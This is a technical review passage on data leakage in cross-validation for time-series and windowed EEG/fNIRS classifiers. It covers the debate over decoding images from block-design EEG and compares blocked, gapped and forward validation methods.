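- The broadband Riemannian classifier compares the pattern of correlations between electrodes with the average pattern for each class. It has no settings to tune.
- The narrowband Riemannian classifier does the same in four frequency bands, after choosing the most informative electrodes in each.
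- The band-power classifier selects 18 measures of signal strength at particular electrodes and frequencies, and combines them linearly.
- The spatial-pattern classifier learns which mixtures of electrodes best separate the classes in each of ten frequency bands, and then selects 18 of the 80 resulting features.

| Classifier | Trained on first block only | One block held out | Ten folds, unshuffled | Ten folds, shuffled |
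|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband Riemannian | 59.4% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Narrowband Riemannian | 65.7% | 67.4% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Band power | 62.5% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Spatial patterns | 65.9% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 85.2% |

The most tunable classifier gained 19.3 points between the first and last columns, and the simplest gained 6.6. Schroeder and colleagues also state that accuracy may differ by up to 30.4%, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval (17.5 to 30.4) rather than a typical difference.

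Part of the 19.3 points could come from more training data, because the scores in the first column come from training on a third of the data, while shuffled folds train on 90%. Holding out one block is a fairer comparison because it trains on two thirds. Compared with that baseline, shuffling adds 15.4 points for the spatial-pattern classifier and 4.3 for the broadband one, so q in the formula above would be about 0.51 and 0.11.

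The remaining difference in training size probably matters little. Doubling the training data from one block to two raised accuracy by 1.7 to 3.9 points, and the confidence intervals for all four classifiers included zero. Going from two thirds of the data to 90% is a much smaller step, and if accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, it would account for at most 1.7 of the 15.4 points.

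The leak also changed which classifier looked best. When the four classifiers trained only on the first block to distinguish the two hardest levels, the narrowband Riemannian classifier significantly outperformed the other three. Under shuffled folds, the spatial-pattern classifier looked best and significantly outperformed the Riemannian one, but its score was also the most inflated. With one block held out, the four did not differ significantly on these levels.

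A much larger experiment on tabular data without time structure provides similar evidence. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Simon Roth put copies of test rows into the training set and measured the effect on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Decision trees gained more than logistic regression, by 0.011 at a 5% duplication rate and by 0.064 at 30%. However, an exact copy is an extreme case of a related window.

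Leaving the folds unshuffled helped little, removing only 3.4 of the 15.4 points for the spatial-pattern classifier. Each of the ten folds then held out an unbroken stretch of roughly 36 to 86 seconds per difficulty level, depending on the data set. This is a form of blocked cross-validation, but the stretches were shorter than the experiment's own blocks, so the rest of the block stayed in the training data.

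In these data, windows a minute or more apart still had enough in common to help the classifier, so the nearest neighbour is not the main problem. This is plausible for EEG. Xu and colleagues cite research by Linkenkaer-Hansen and co-workers, who found that the strength of some brain rhythms stays correlated for at least several hundred seconds while people rest. A gap of a few seconds would remove very little of that correlation.

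Holding out whole blocks can also fail if neighbouring blocks have the same label. In one of the three data sets, people did all the repetitions of a level in a row and returned on two later days. Schroeder and colleagues normally treated each day as a block. When they used only the first day and treated the consecutive repetitions as blocks, accuracy was 10.1 points higher on average, even under the two strictest schemes. Some of the increase may be real, because the electrodes stayed in place within a day and the classifier was not tested on a new session. But in this design, time and task level are nearly indistinguishable. The same problem is central to the dispute over reading images from EEG.

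### One window per trial

The effect can be very small. *fNIRSAtlas* (Mäkelä and Ruotsalo, 2026) tested ten models on 23 tasks from 19 public data collections. The recordings came from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen. Each model was trained and tested on data from the same person, first with five shuffled folds and then with five consecutive blocks.

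Average accuracy fell from 59.9% to 58.6%. Accuracy fell in 16 of the 23 tasks and rose in the other seven, a pattern that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Four tasks accounted for most of the drop, with losses of 12.3, 5.8, 4.2 and 3.5 points. Without those four, the average loss was 0.3 points.

Class imbalance may explain part of even the larger losses. In the same four tasks, consecutive blocks contained very uneven mixtures of classes. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo measured the imbalance as the share of a test block's trials that would have to change class to match the person's overall mixture. This share ranged from 0.18 to 0.44 in the four tasks and never exceeded 0.15 elsewhere. A test block full of one class leaves too few examples of that class for training, which can lower accuracy even when there is no leakage.

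In two of the four tasks, including the one that lost 12.3 points, the mix of classes varied greatly between recording sessions. With shuffled folds, a model could have used the session as a clue to the class, so leakage may have contributed in those tasks. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo point out that blocked folds do not solve this problem, because the experiments themselves confounded class with session.

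Several features of the benchmark explain why the other tasks changed so little. It covers short responses to a stimulus, and each stimulus generally supplies one window, usually of about 15 seconds, so the training set usually contains no other windows from a test window's trial. The classes were also spread fairly evenly over time, so a window's recording time is of little use for predicting its class. Filtering removed slow drift and heartbeat, and subtracting a baseline removed differences in signal level between trials. Filtering alone might not have been enough, since Xu and colleagues found that a network could exploit EEG autocorrelation in every frequency band they tried.

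Two four-class emotion tasks contrast with DEAP. Under shuffled folds, the models averaged 31.4% and 23.0% on them, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shuffling did not produce high scores without a strong real signal or several windows per trial.

Another task comes from an n-back experiment that Schroeder and colleagues also used, in which 26 people did 27 runs of 40 seconds each. The fNIRS benchmark takes one window from each run, and accuracy was 41.4% with shuffled folds and 42.4% with blocked ones. Schroeder and colleagues cut the EEG from each run into 20 windows. The number of windows is the obvious reason for the different results, but the signals and classifiers also differ and may contribute.

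The ranking of models hardly changed either. The sixth and seventh models swapped places, and a linear classifier came first under both kinds of folds. No model lost more than 2.5 points on average.

### Correlation or drift

The best-controlled comparison outside brain recordings also found a small average effect. Random five-fold cross-validation usually trains on more data than forward validation, which gives it an unfair advantage, so Roth built a control that trained on the same numbers of rows as forward validation but shuffled their order. The difference in AUC between this control and forward validation measures the effect of respecting time order, with training size held constant.

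| Data | Data sets | Average advantage of shuffled rows (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine timestamps, not financial | 14 | +0.023 |
| Time-like column names but no real time order | 23 | +0.002 |
| Currency prices | 92 | −0.006 |

Roth included the currency series as a control, reasoning that prices in an efficient market have no temporal structure for a model to exploit. The currency result shows that random folds do not inflate scores merely because the data have timestamps.

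The average effect of +0.023 is uncertain. The effect was positive in only 8 of the 14 data sets, and a fair coin would land heads at least 8 times in 14 tosses about 40% of the time. The largest effect, +0.12, came from a subsample of 20,000 rows of the credit card fraud data. On the full 284,000 rows, the effect was +0.013. If the average includes the larger figure, that one data set accounts for more than a third of it.

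Roth attributes the effect to drift, a change over time in the relation between features and answer, as when fraudsters adopt new methods. Forward validation scores therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting the future as well as the loss of training examples close in time to the test examples. Drift alone can produce the whole difference between random and forward validation scores, even if neighbouring errors are uncorrelated.

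For example, suppose each answer is s·x plus independent noise, where x is a fresh random number with variance 1 and the slope s rises steadily from 1 to 2 during the recording. We fit a regression with a single slope to a large amount of data, and the table shows how much its mean squared error exceeds the noise variance.

| Test | Excess squared error |
|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.083 |
| Five blocked folds | 0.128 |
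| Train on first half, test on second | 0.271 |

Training on random folds gives a slope of about 1.5, the average for the whole recording. Training on the first half gives 1.25, which is too low for the second half. Neighbouring rows have unrelated values of x and unrelated noise, and the regression gives no extra weight to the rows closest in time, so no test row benefits from having its neighbours in training. The random-fold score still overstates how well the model would predict future data.

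Adding blocked folds to Roth's comparison would help separate the effects of correlation and drift. Blocked folds remove close neighbours but still train on data from both before and after most test rows. A large drop in score from random to blocked folds would point to correlation, and a large drop from blocked folds to forward validation would point to drift. The separation would be imperfect because drift already lowers the blocked-fold score somewhat in this example.

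Differences of this size also depend on the day chosen for testing. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, trained three models to predict clicks on online ads, using ten days of records. With one five-day training window, a random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than testing on the next day. Moving the window forward by a day reduced the difference to less than 0.001 in either direction.

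Training size may explain part of this, because the random split had 20% more training rows than the first window and only 1% more than the second. But it can't explain all of the variation, because for the second window the random split's advantage grew to between 0.009 and 0.019 on the third and fourth days after training, with the same models and training data.

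## The dispute over reading images from EEG

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* that a neural network could identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at from half a second of EEG. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. At least 14 later works used the same recordings, some of them to generate pictures of what people were seeing. A group at Purdue University then argued that the network had recognised when each stretch of EEG was recorded, and that this was enough to identify the object. The two groups have since published re-analyses, new recordings and rebuttals, so this score is easier to check for leakage than most.

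### How the images were shown

Six people each viewed 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes in ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. The classes included German shepherds, pizzas and grand pianos. All 50 photographs of a class appeared in a row for half a second each, so each person saw each class in a single 25-second block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. People saw ten classes per session, over four sessions, and rested in between, according to *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020), a reply by a team that includes five of the six original researchers.

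The researchers split the data by photograph, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. When the network classified a response from one person's pizza block, about 40 of the other 49 responses from the same 25 seconds were in its training set. Each block was therefore one trial cut into 50 windows with the same label.

### Single readings and slow drift

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, re-analysed the published recordings and made new ones. On the published data, an LSTM, the type of network used originally, scored 93.7%, a linear support vector machine 94.0% and a convolutional network 97.4%, so the high score did not depend on using an LSTM.

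They then shortened the windows from 440 milliseconds to one, which leaves a single reading from each electrode, and took that reading from a random moment during each image. The LSTM still scored 92.9%, a plain feed-forward network 92.1% and the support vector machine 90.3%. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so one reading at an unknown moment cannot capture its course. The classifiers therefore didn't need to follow the response over time, though they could still have been detecting a steady mental state that comes from looking at pizzas for 25 seconds.

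According to the 2017 paper, a filter had removed everything slower than 14 cycles a second (14 Hz), including slow drift. The original researchers told Li and colleagues by email that this was a misprint and that they had not applied the filter. When Li and colleagues removed the slow part of the signal, the LSTM's accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4% with a cut-off of 14 Hz, and to 29.7% with a cut-off of 5 Hz. About 60 percentage points of accuracy therefore depended on slow activity. The remaining 32% is 13 times chance, but the filter test can't show whether it comes from the pictures or from some other trace of the block, because they did not change the split between training and test data.

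### Random order and false labels

Li and colleagues next recorded one person viewing the same 2,000 images twice, once in the original blocks and once in random order. In the random-order recording, each stretch of 50 images contained a mixture of classes. They also gave this recording a set of false labels, one for each stretch, regardless of what the images showed. White and Power similarly swapped the labels of whole film clips. The table gives the results without the filter.

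| Classifier | Blocks, true classes | Random order, true classes | Random order, one false label per stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 100.0% | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 100.0% | 1.4% | 99.8% |
| Convolutional network | 85.9% | 2.1% | 95.4% |
| LSTM | 63.1% | 0.7% | 76.7% |
| Feed-forward network | 21.9% | 1.5% | 37.8% |

The last column shows that a classifier can score near-perfectly by recognising the stretch of recording, without using any information about the pictures. With the filter applied, the convolutional network scored 60.5% on blocks with true classes and 47.7% on blocks with false labels, while most other classifiers fell to near chance in both tests. Video clips of 12 kinds of activity gave the same pattern as the photographs.

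The middle column is harder to interpret. These classifiers could not identify the class from 50 responses per class once class was no longer linked to time. That might mean that the blocks had revealed only the time of each response, or that showing images in random order weakens the brain's response to each one.

### Holding out whole blocks

The most direct test is to train on some blocks and test on others. The 2017 recordings barely allow this because each person saw each class in only one block. Holding out someone's pizza block leaves no pizza responses from that person to train on. Li and colleagues therefore trained on five people and tested on the sixth. Accuracy fell to between 1.8% and 4.2%, about chance, for every classifier, window length and set of electrodes.

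This test changes the person as well as the block. EEG differs a lot between people, so a model might have learned what pizza responses look like in five people and still fail on a sixth. The result shows that the 82.9% did not carry over to new people, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on the same people in a second pizza block.

In 2021, Li, Johansen and colleagues published an expanded version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. They recorded six people, five of whom went through the blocks at least twice, so they could train on one run and test on another from the same person. When both runs showed the classes in the same order, accuracy fell steeply but stayed above chance without the filter, and fell to chance with it.

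Only one person also had a run with the classes in a different order, and accuracy on that run was at chance. The paper is inconsistent about whether this comparison used the filter. If the data were unfiltered, the result shows that the remaining accuracy between same-order runs came from the shared order. If they were filtered, the result adds little, because filtered accuracy was already at chance with the order unchanged.

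Holding out an entire recording does not stop the leak if the images come in the same order in every recording, with pizzas always appearing twelve minutes in, for example. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2020) describes EEG as carrying a kind of clock, and points to a study by another group that trained on one session and tested on a second with the same order of images.

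### The reply

Palazzo and colleagues accept that the 2017 score was too high because slow drift remained in the data. But they argue that most of the accuracy that remains after filtering is real.

Their main evidence comes from retraining several networks on the 2017 recordings, using only fast activity, between 55 and 95 Hz. The original network scored 21.8%, two networks from other groups about 32%, and their own newer one, EEG-ChannelNet, 48.8%. They think leakage is unlikely to explain this result, because a signal that cycles 55 or more times a second should stop resembling itself almost at once.

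Although a 70 Hz rhythm oscillates quickly, its strength can change slowly. It can be strong throughout one block and weak throughout the next, and a network can learn the difference. Xu and colleagues found exploitable autocorrelation in every frequency band they tried.

A second argument uses the ten-second blank screens between blocks. They reason that if drift identified a block, it should carry over into the blank next to it. They trained networks on EEG from the image blocks, tested them on EEG from the blanks, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the class shown just before or after the blank. Chance was 5%, and the networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%. This is decent evidence against a drift that continues unchanged when the images stop. But a blank screen removes the flicker of images every half second, which may change the EEG enough to stop a network recognising the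 block. A test closer to the disputed split would give each blank its own label, train on part of each blank and test on the rest.

They also repeated the false-label experiment with six people and half as many images. In the bands they used for most of their analysis, accuracy was between 5.1% and 11.4%, at most nine points above the 2.5% they took as chance. Accuracy was higher with the filter that Li and colleagues had used. The table compares these results with accuracy on the true classes in blocks. "Pooled" means that one network was trained on all six people.

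| Network and recordings | Blocks, true classes | Random order, false labels |
|---|---|---|
| EEG-ChannelNet, pooled | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| EEG-ChannelNet, each person separately | 22.0% | 8.9% |
| Convolutional network, pooled | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Convolutional network, each person separately | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Convolutional network, each person separately, recordings by Li and colleagues | 53.4% | 53.3% |

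This is the best argument in the reply. If recognising the block fully explained the accuracy, the two columns should match, as they do in the last row. In the recordings by Palazzo and colleagues, they differ widely, by almost 25 points for pooled EEG-ChannelNet.

The two columns come from different recordings, though, and several differences would make the false labels harder to learn. In the random-order recording, each person saw 1,000 images, enough for only 20 stretches of 50. A chance level of 2.5% implies 40 labels, so each label probably covered half a stretch and had half as many training examples as a class in 2017. The random-order recording was also a single session. In 2017 the classes were spread over four sessions, so a network that recognised only the session could narrow 40 classes down to ten. The rests between sessions may have kept people alert, but may also have made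 the blocks easier to tell apart.

### Long sessions and pooled training

Palazzo and colleagues also offer reasons why the Purdue recordings might contain an unusually strong leak and a weak response to the images. People watched for over 23 minutes without a reported break, and attention can start to fade after about eight minutes. Unlike in 2017, no eye tracker confirmed that they were looking at the screen. The images followed each other with no gap, so in the random-order version the response to a picture of a dog could continue after a piano appeared.

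To support the point about length, they list four experiments in order of duration. The convolutional network's score above chance rises from 4.4 points at about 4 minutes to 17.1 at 11 minutes, 50.3 at 23 and 61.9 at 28. But the experiments also differ in other ways. The 4-minute figure comes from the blank screens and the others from false labels, the two longest experiments were run in a different laboratory, and the last one used videos with 12 classes.

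Their remaining objection is that Li and colleagues trained on each person separately. Drift differs from person to person, so pooling their data should force a network to learn something more general. This may hold for the convolutional network, whose score on false labels fell from 19.6% to 15.5% with pooling, but not for EEG-ChannelNet, the network behind the 50% result, whose score on false labels rose from 8.9% to 15.8%.

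Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They added an artificial drift-like pattern to the data, and EEG-ChannelNet's accuracy on blocks was 80.3% when people were analysed separately and 91.6% when their data were pooled. Pooling six people still leaves every person's blocks in both the training and test sets.

### Does this answer the held-out blocks?

None of these experiments tests a network on a block of images it did not train on. The 48.8% comes from the 2017 split, which put about 40 responses from each test block in the training set. Palazzo and colleagues stress how much EEG varies between people. That variation could explain why accuracy fell to chance on a sixth person, but it is not evidence that a network can classify responses from a block it did not train on.

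The figures from Palazzo and colleagues imply a testable prediction. In the formula used earlier for EEG, random-fold accuracy is q + (1 − q)·a, where q is the probability of recognising the block and a is the accuracy on new blocks. For pooled EEG-ChannelNet, the false-label score of 15.8% gives a q of about 0.14, so a must be about 0.31 to produce the 40.5% accuracy on the true classes. If the leak is as small as they measured, the network should score roughly 31% on a second set of blocks from the same people, shown in a different order. A score of 3% would mean that nearly all of the 40.5% came from leakage.

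The experiment could answer both groups' objections by using short sessions, rests and an eye tracker, and by showing every class in several separate blocks. Until someone runs it, the filtered score should not count as evidence that the network reads images from EEG.

### Larger recordings and averaged responses

The Purdue group instead collected more data, with the images in random order. Ahmed and colleagues showed one person 40,000 images, 1,000 from each class, in ten sessions over about five months. Each image appeared for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank, which left more time for each response. The averaged EEG showed a clear response to the images in all 100 runs, so the person was evidently watching.

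They used five random folds, which was safe because the classes came in random order. The convolutional network scored 5.1% and the support vector machine 5.0%, both significantly above the chance level of 2.5%. The LSTM, the type of network used in 2017, scored 2.2%.

*Confounds in the Data* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2022) argued that EEG-ChannelNet and its new methods of analysis did not remove the problem in the 2017 recordings. In *Still an Ineffective Method With Supertrials/ERPs*, Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023) averaged several responses to the same class before classification to reduce noise. They kept the responses behind the training and test averages separate. With averages of 20 responses, EEGNet, one of the networks from another group, reached 17.5% accuracy. EEG-ChannelNet stayed at chance however many responses they averaged.

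Bharadwaj and colleagues present this as an answer to the complaint about long sessions. The new runs lasted over 20 minutes, nearly as long as the old ones, but some classifiers could still identify the class. Averaging responses also raised some classifiers above chance on the original Purdue recordings. Inattention therefore did not eliminate the response to the images, although it could have weakened it. The 17.5% and 48.8% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from averages of 20 responses and the second from single responses.

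Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024) responded with a short *Rebuttal* in the same journal. They call the evaluation ineffective and unfair, and say that the claims against their method have no basis in the cognitive neuroscience literature.

Both groups accept that slow drift inflated the original 82.9% accuracy and that a classifier can use drift to identify a block. Both also found that accuracy on the true classes was at chance when they showed a few dozen images per class in random order. Palazzo and colleagues got 2.1% to 3.0% in their own recording.

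The Purdue group thinks single responses contained little class information, while Palazzo and colleagues think showing the images in random order suppresses it. They also disagree about whether the roughly 50% accuracy that remains after filtering comes from the images, and whether short sessions and pooled training make a block design safe for classification.

### Practice since

Some later work avoids the problem by using recordings in which the images were shown in random order. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the public data set THINGS-EEG2 partly for this reason, and cites the Purdue critique. Ten people viewed images for a tenth of a second each. The task was to pick the image a person had seen from 200 candidates, none of which showed a kind of object used in training. The best combination of models was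 right 62.5% of the time, against a chance level of 0.5%.

This result also counts against the more pessimistic claims from Purdue, such as the 2020 suggestion by Ahmed and colleagues that accurate classification of many objects from EEG might be impossible. The newer models have a large advantage, though, because each test response is an average over 80 showings of the same image. When Rajabi and colleagues tested on people absent from training, average accuracy was between 7.9% and 12.9%. That is much lower but still far above chance, so some information about images carries over between people, at least in averaged responses.

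Block designs are still used in other EEG research. Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, identify two 2025 handwriting studies that recorded all the examples of a letter together. In one of the data sets, the classifier mostly confused letters that are next to each other in the alphabet, such as f and g. A classifier that read hand movements should confuse letters that people write in similar ways. If the experimenters recorded the letters in alphabetical order, f and g were recorded one after the other, and a classifier that had learned the time of recording would confuse them. In that case, the mistakes are strong circumstantial evidence that the classifier had learned the time of recording.

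For their own recordings, Ravishankar and colleagues mixed four letters (L, O, V and W) in a pseudo-random order and used unshuffled cross-validation folds. When four people wrote the letters, the best model averaged 41.3% accuracy (chance was 25%). In the two people tested on sessions absent from training, accuracy ranged from 27.3% to 42.5%. When people only imagined writing, average accuracy was 28.8%, and on new sessions it was no longer significantly above chance.

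## Whether splitting by blocks over-corrects

The handwriting researchers used blocked folds, the usual remedy for the leak. Blocking sometimes makes scores too low, as critics say, but much of the apparent underestimate reflects how hard the intended use really is. Some of the rest comes from training on less data, which an analyst can often correct for. When forecasting researchers compared blocked scores with true errors, the scores were mostly close to the truth or slightly too good.

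### One series, nine splits

Take twenty readings, numbered in the order of recording. The table shows one round of each scheme.

| Scheme | Trained on | Discarded | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random five-fold | The other 16 | None | 3, 7, 12, 18 |
| Random five-fold, dropping 2 on each side of every test point | 15 | The other 15 | 3, 7, 12, 18 |
| Blocked five-fold | 1–8, 13–20 | None | 9–12 |
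| Blocked five-fold, gap of 2 | 1–6, 15–20 | 7–8, 13–14 | 9–12 |
| h-block, h = 2 | 1–7, 13–20 | 8–9, 11–12 | 10 |
| hv-block, h = 2, v = 1 | 1–6, 14–20 | 7–8, 12–13 | 9–11 |
| Purging, then an embargo of 2 | 1–5, 18–20 | 6–8, 13–17 | 9–12 |
| Grouped (1–10 from one person, 11–20 from another) | 11–20 | None | 1–10 |
| Forward validation, gap of 2 | 1–6 | 7–8 | 9–12 |

The second row shows why gaps work poorly with random folds. Setting aside four scattered test points and their neighbours leaves only one reading for training. Cerqueira and colleagues warn that a model trained on so little data may underfit. An unbroken test block needs only two gaps, one at each end.

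*Beyond average warming* (2026), a statistical study of temperature patterns within the day, describes a general method for making blocked folds with a gap. The method divides n observations into K blocks of length m, where m is n/K rounded down. Block r runs from observation (r − 1)m + 1 to observation rm, and the training set is everything except that block and the g observations on either side. The study sets both K and g to 5.

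Burman, Chow and Nolan introduced h-block cross-validation in 1994. It tests each reading in the series in turn, leaving the h readings on each side out of the training data. Cooper and colleagues report that Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed making h a fixed proportion of the series length.

Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, showed that when analysts use h-block to choose between models, it keeps some tendency to pick ones with unnecessary terms, however long the series. Racine's alternative, hv-block, tests 2v + 1 neighbouring readings at once. It removes this tendency only if the test set grows so much faster than the training set that it ends up with nearly all the data. That may suit an analyst who wants to know which model is correct, but it is a poor way to estimate how well a model trained on all the data will perform.

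Racine's simulations favoured hv-block, but the theoretical argument for it assumed that every pair of readings appears together in the same number of test sets. Zheng (2019), in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD*, pointed out that this is false, so nobody has yet proved that hv-block reliably finds the right model. In the twenty-reading example, hv-block does not even test every reading equally often, because it tests the first once and most of the others three times.

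López de Prado described purging and embargo, which are for labels that span a period of time, in *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018). Suppose each label records whether a price will be higher three readings later. The labels for the test block, readings 9 to 12, then depend on prices up to reading 15. Purging drops every training reading whose label covers any of the same period, here 6 to 8 and 13 to 15. The embargo drops the next few readings, 16 and 17, because their features may be computed partly from prices in the test period. There is no embargo before the test block, since a model in use would have that earlier data.

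Forward validation never trains on data from after the test period. The next round in the example would train on readings 1 to 10, drop 11 and 12, and test on 13 to 16. Some versions discard the oldest readings as they go, which helps if the process is changing.

### Choosing the gap

A gap has to cover the samples that two windows share, the distance from the inputs to the answer, and any correlation left after that. Let L be the window length and s the step. Let H be how far the answer lies beyond the window (zero if the label describes the window itself), and c the lag at which the remaining correlation becomes negligible, all in samples. The number of windows to drop on each side is then

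g = (L + H + c)/s, rounded up, minus 1.

If an autocorrelation below 0.05 counts as negligible, an AR(1) process with coefficient φ reaches that threshold at lag c = ln 0.05 / ln φ. Rounded up to a whole time step, c is 29 for φ = 0.9 and 299 for φ = 0.99.

| Data | L | H | c | s | Windows to drop on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone activity data, shared samples only | 128 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 1 |
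| The same, φ = 0.9 | 128 | 0 | 29 | 64 | 2 |
| The same, φ = 0.99 | 128 | 0 | 299 | 64 | 6 |
| The same, drift lasting five minutes | 128 | 0 | 15,000 | 64 | 236 |
| Ten days of weather, forecast three days ahead | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| The same, φ = 0.9 | 10 | 3 | 29 | 1 | 41 |

A gap of 236 windows is five minutes on each side, which may be longer than the recording. When drift is that slow, holding out whole recordings or days is simpler. If a label lasts for a whole trial, the gap should reach the end of the trial, which means holding out the whole trial.

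The 0.05 threshold is cautious for some models. For the nearest-neighbour model in the pure-noise example, the squared error at a distance of h steps is too low by a fraction φ^h. For ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, the leak fades faster. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, show that

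error near the training data ≈ (1 − r) × error far from it,

where r is the share of the test point's variance that the best linear prediction from the training points can explain. For an AR(1) process tested h steps after training ends, r is φ^(2h). With φ = 0.9, bringing the bias down to 5% takes 29 steps for the nearest-neighbour model and 15 for ridge regression. Atanasov and colleagues simulated a correlation that decays over about 100 steps. Their formula implies that testing five steps past the training data would then show only about a tenth of the long-run error.

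Long blocks remove most of the leakage even without a gap, because only the readings near their edges are strongly correlated with training readings. In a pure-noise series of 1,000 readings with φ = 0.9, random folds understate the nearest-neighbour model's error by about 90%, while five blocks of 200 readings understate it by about 7%. Adding a gap of 29 readings reduces this to 0.3% and removes at most 58 of the 800 training readings. The gap matters much more when blocks are short.

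The value of c depends mainly on how correlated the model's errors are, so an analyst should estimate that correlation from errors on long held-out blocks. Errors from random folds can look uncorrelated just because the model copies neighbours. If a forecaster's errors really are uncorrelated, c is zero, and Bergmeir's result implies that the rest of the gap is usually unnecessary too. A gap of 29 readings also makes the test harder than the real task if the model will always predict the next reading from the latest one.

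### Where the pessimism comes from

Training on less data makes a score too low if the final model will train on everything. Ordinary cross-validation already has this problem, but gaps and forward validation make it worse. Aue and Burman (2018), in *Estimation of prediction error in time series*, work out the size of the effect for stationary series. The expected squared error of a forecaster trained on n observations is roughly

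noise + error from using the wrong kind of model + b/n,

where b is a constant. Only the last term depends on the amount of data. Forward validation averages the errors of models trained on fewer than n observations, which multiplies b/n by 1.39 if testing starts halfway through the series and by 1.72 if it starts at 30%. Suppose b/n is a tenth as large as the other two terms together. The estimated error is then 3.5% or 6.5% too high. The excess could be larger for a deep network that is still improving quickly with more data, as it could for Schroeder and colleagues' classifiers when they trained on the first block only.

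Aue and Burman also show how to remove most of this bias.

1. At each time t, train on the data so far. Take the squared error on the next observation and subtract the average squared error on the training data.
2. Multiply the difference by t/n. The difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, so this converts it to the size expected with n observations.
3. Average the converted differences and add the result to the training error of the model fitted to all the data.

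They advise against a more elaborate correction because it makes the estimate more variable. According to Arlot and Celisse, the original h-block method also included a corrective term.

Holding out whole trials can also unbalance the classes. If there are two classes with six trials each and the analyst holds out one trial at a time, the training set has six trials of one class and five of the other, and the held-out trial always belongs to the class with five. A model that finds no signal and always predicts the more common class in the training set then scores 0% instead of 50%. This is purely an estimation error, and holding out one trial of each class together prevents it.

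Rabinowicz and Rosset object that blocks at the edge of the data force a model to extrapolate, even when its intended use does not require it. In the earlier example of drift, where the slope of a relation rises steadily from 1 to 2, splitting the data into five blocks gives an excess squared error of 0.253 in the first and last blocks, 0.066 in the second and fourth, and 0.003 in the middle one. The average is 0.128, and the two end blocks contribute 79% of it. This average is too pessimistic if the model will fill long gaps in the recording, and too optimistic if it will predict what happens after the recording ends, where the last block is a better guide. Reporting the error for each block lets readers assess the model for either use.

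Rabinowicz and Rosset also complain that when each cluster of related data forms one fold, the number of clusters fixes the number of folds. With only three recordings, the score is based on three tests and may be much too high or much too low. This makes the score imprecise rather than pessimistic, and random folds would hide this imprecision without reducing it.

Models trained on a few long trials can learn quirks of those trials, which may be why White and Power's whole-trial scores fell below their benchmark for true accuracy. But that benchmark came from models trained on many short trials. A model trained on the few long ones might really do that badly on a new trial, in which case the score is right and the experiment needs more trials.

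### Comparisons with a known true error

Cerqueira and colleagues compared eleven methods of estimating a model's error to find the most accurate, using 62 real series that included water consumption, share prices and river flows. They applied each method to the first 70% of a series, then compared its estimate with the model's actual error on the last 30%. The model was a rule-based regression that predicted the next value from past values. Half of the series were stationary by their test.

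| Series | Most accurate by average rank | Least accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, each value depends on the last three | Forward validation in blocks with a gap | Single test at the end |
| Synthetic, each value depends on the latest two random shocks | Blocked folds with a gap | Forward validation |
| 31 real series, stationary | Random folds | – |
| 31 real series, non-stationary | Single test at the end, and repeated forward tests | Random folds among the worst |

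The repeated forward tests used ten random points in the series, each time training on the 60% of the data before the point and testing on the next 10%. On a third synthetic process, which had a seasonal pattern, the methods performed similarly. Across all the real series, the repeated tests ranked best, and blocked folds were the best form of cross-validation.

Cross-validation, including the blocked kinds, tended to understate the true error, while methods that tested only on later data tended to overstate it. So in these series blocking, if anything, corrected too little. The rankings don't show how large the differences were, and a method with a good average rank may still have produced a few very bad estimates.

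The results provide little evidence about windowed classifiers. Every model predicted a series from its own past, with enough past values to capture most of the dependence, so Bergmeir's exception probably applied to many of the stationary series, which would explain why random folds did well. Cerqueira and colleagues cite a closer comparison, an earlier study by Mozetič, Torgo and Cerqueira of sentiment classifiers on large, time-ordered sets of tweets. In that study, random folds were significantly worse than blocked ones, and the best cross-validation method was about as accurate as the best method that tested only on later data.

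In *Validation Strategies for Deep Learning-Based Groundwater Level Time Series Prediction*, Doll, Liesch and colleagues tested neural networks that predicted weekly groundwater levels at 100 wells in Brandenburg, Germany. The networks used the previous 52 weeks of weather but no past groundwater levels. The researchers estimated the error from the first 80% of each record and measured the true error on the last 20%. The table shows the median absolute difference between the two, in metres.

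| Network and series | Five blocked folds | Five repeated forward tests | Single test at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, stationary | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Convolutional, non-stationary | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| LSTM, stationary | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| LSTM, non-stationary | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

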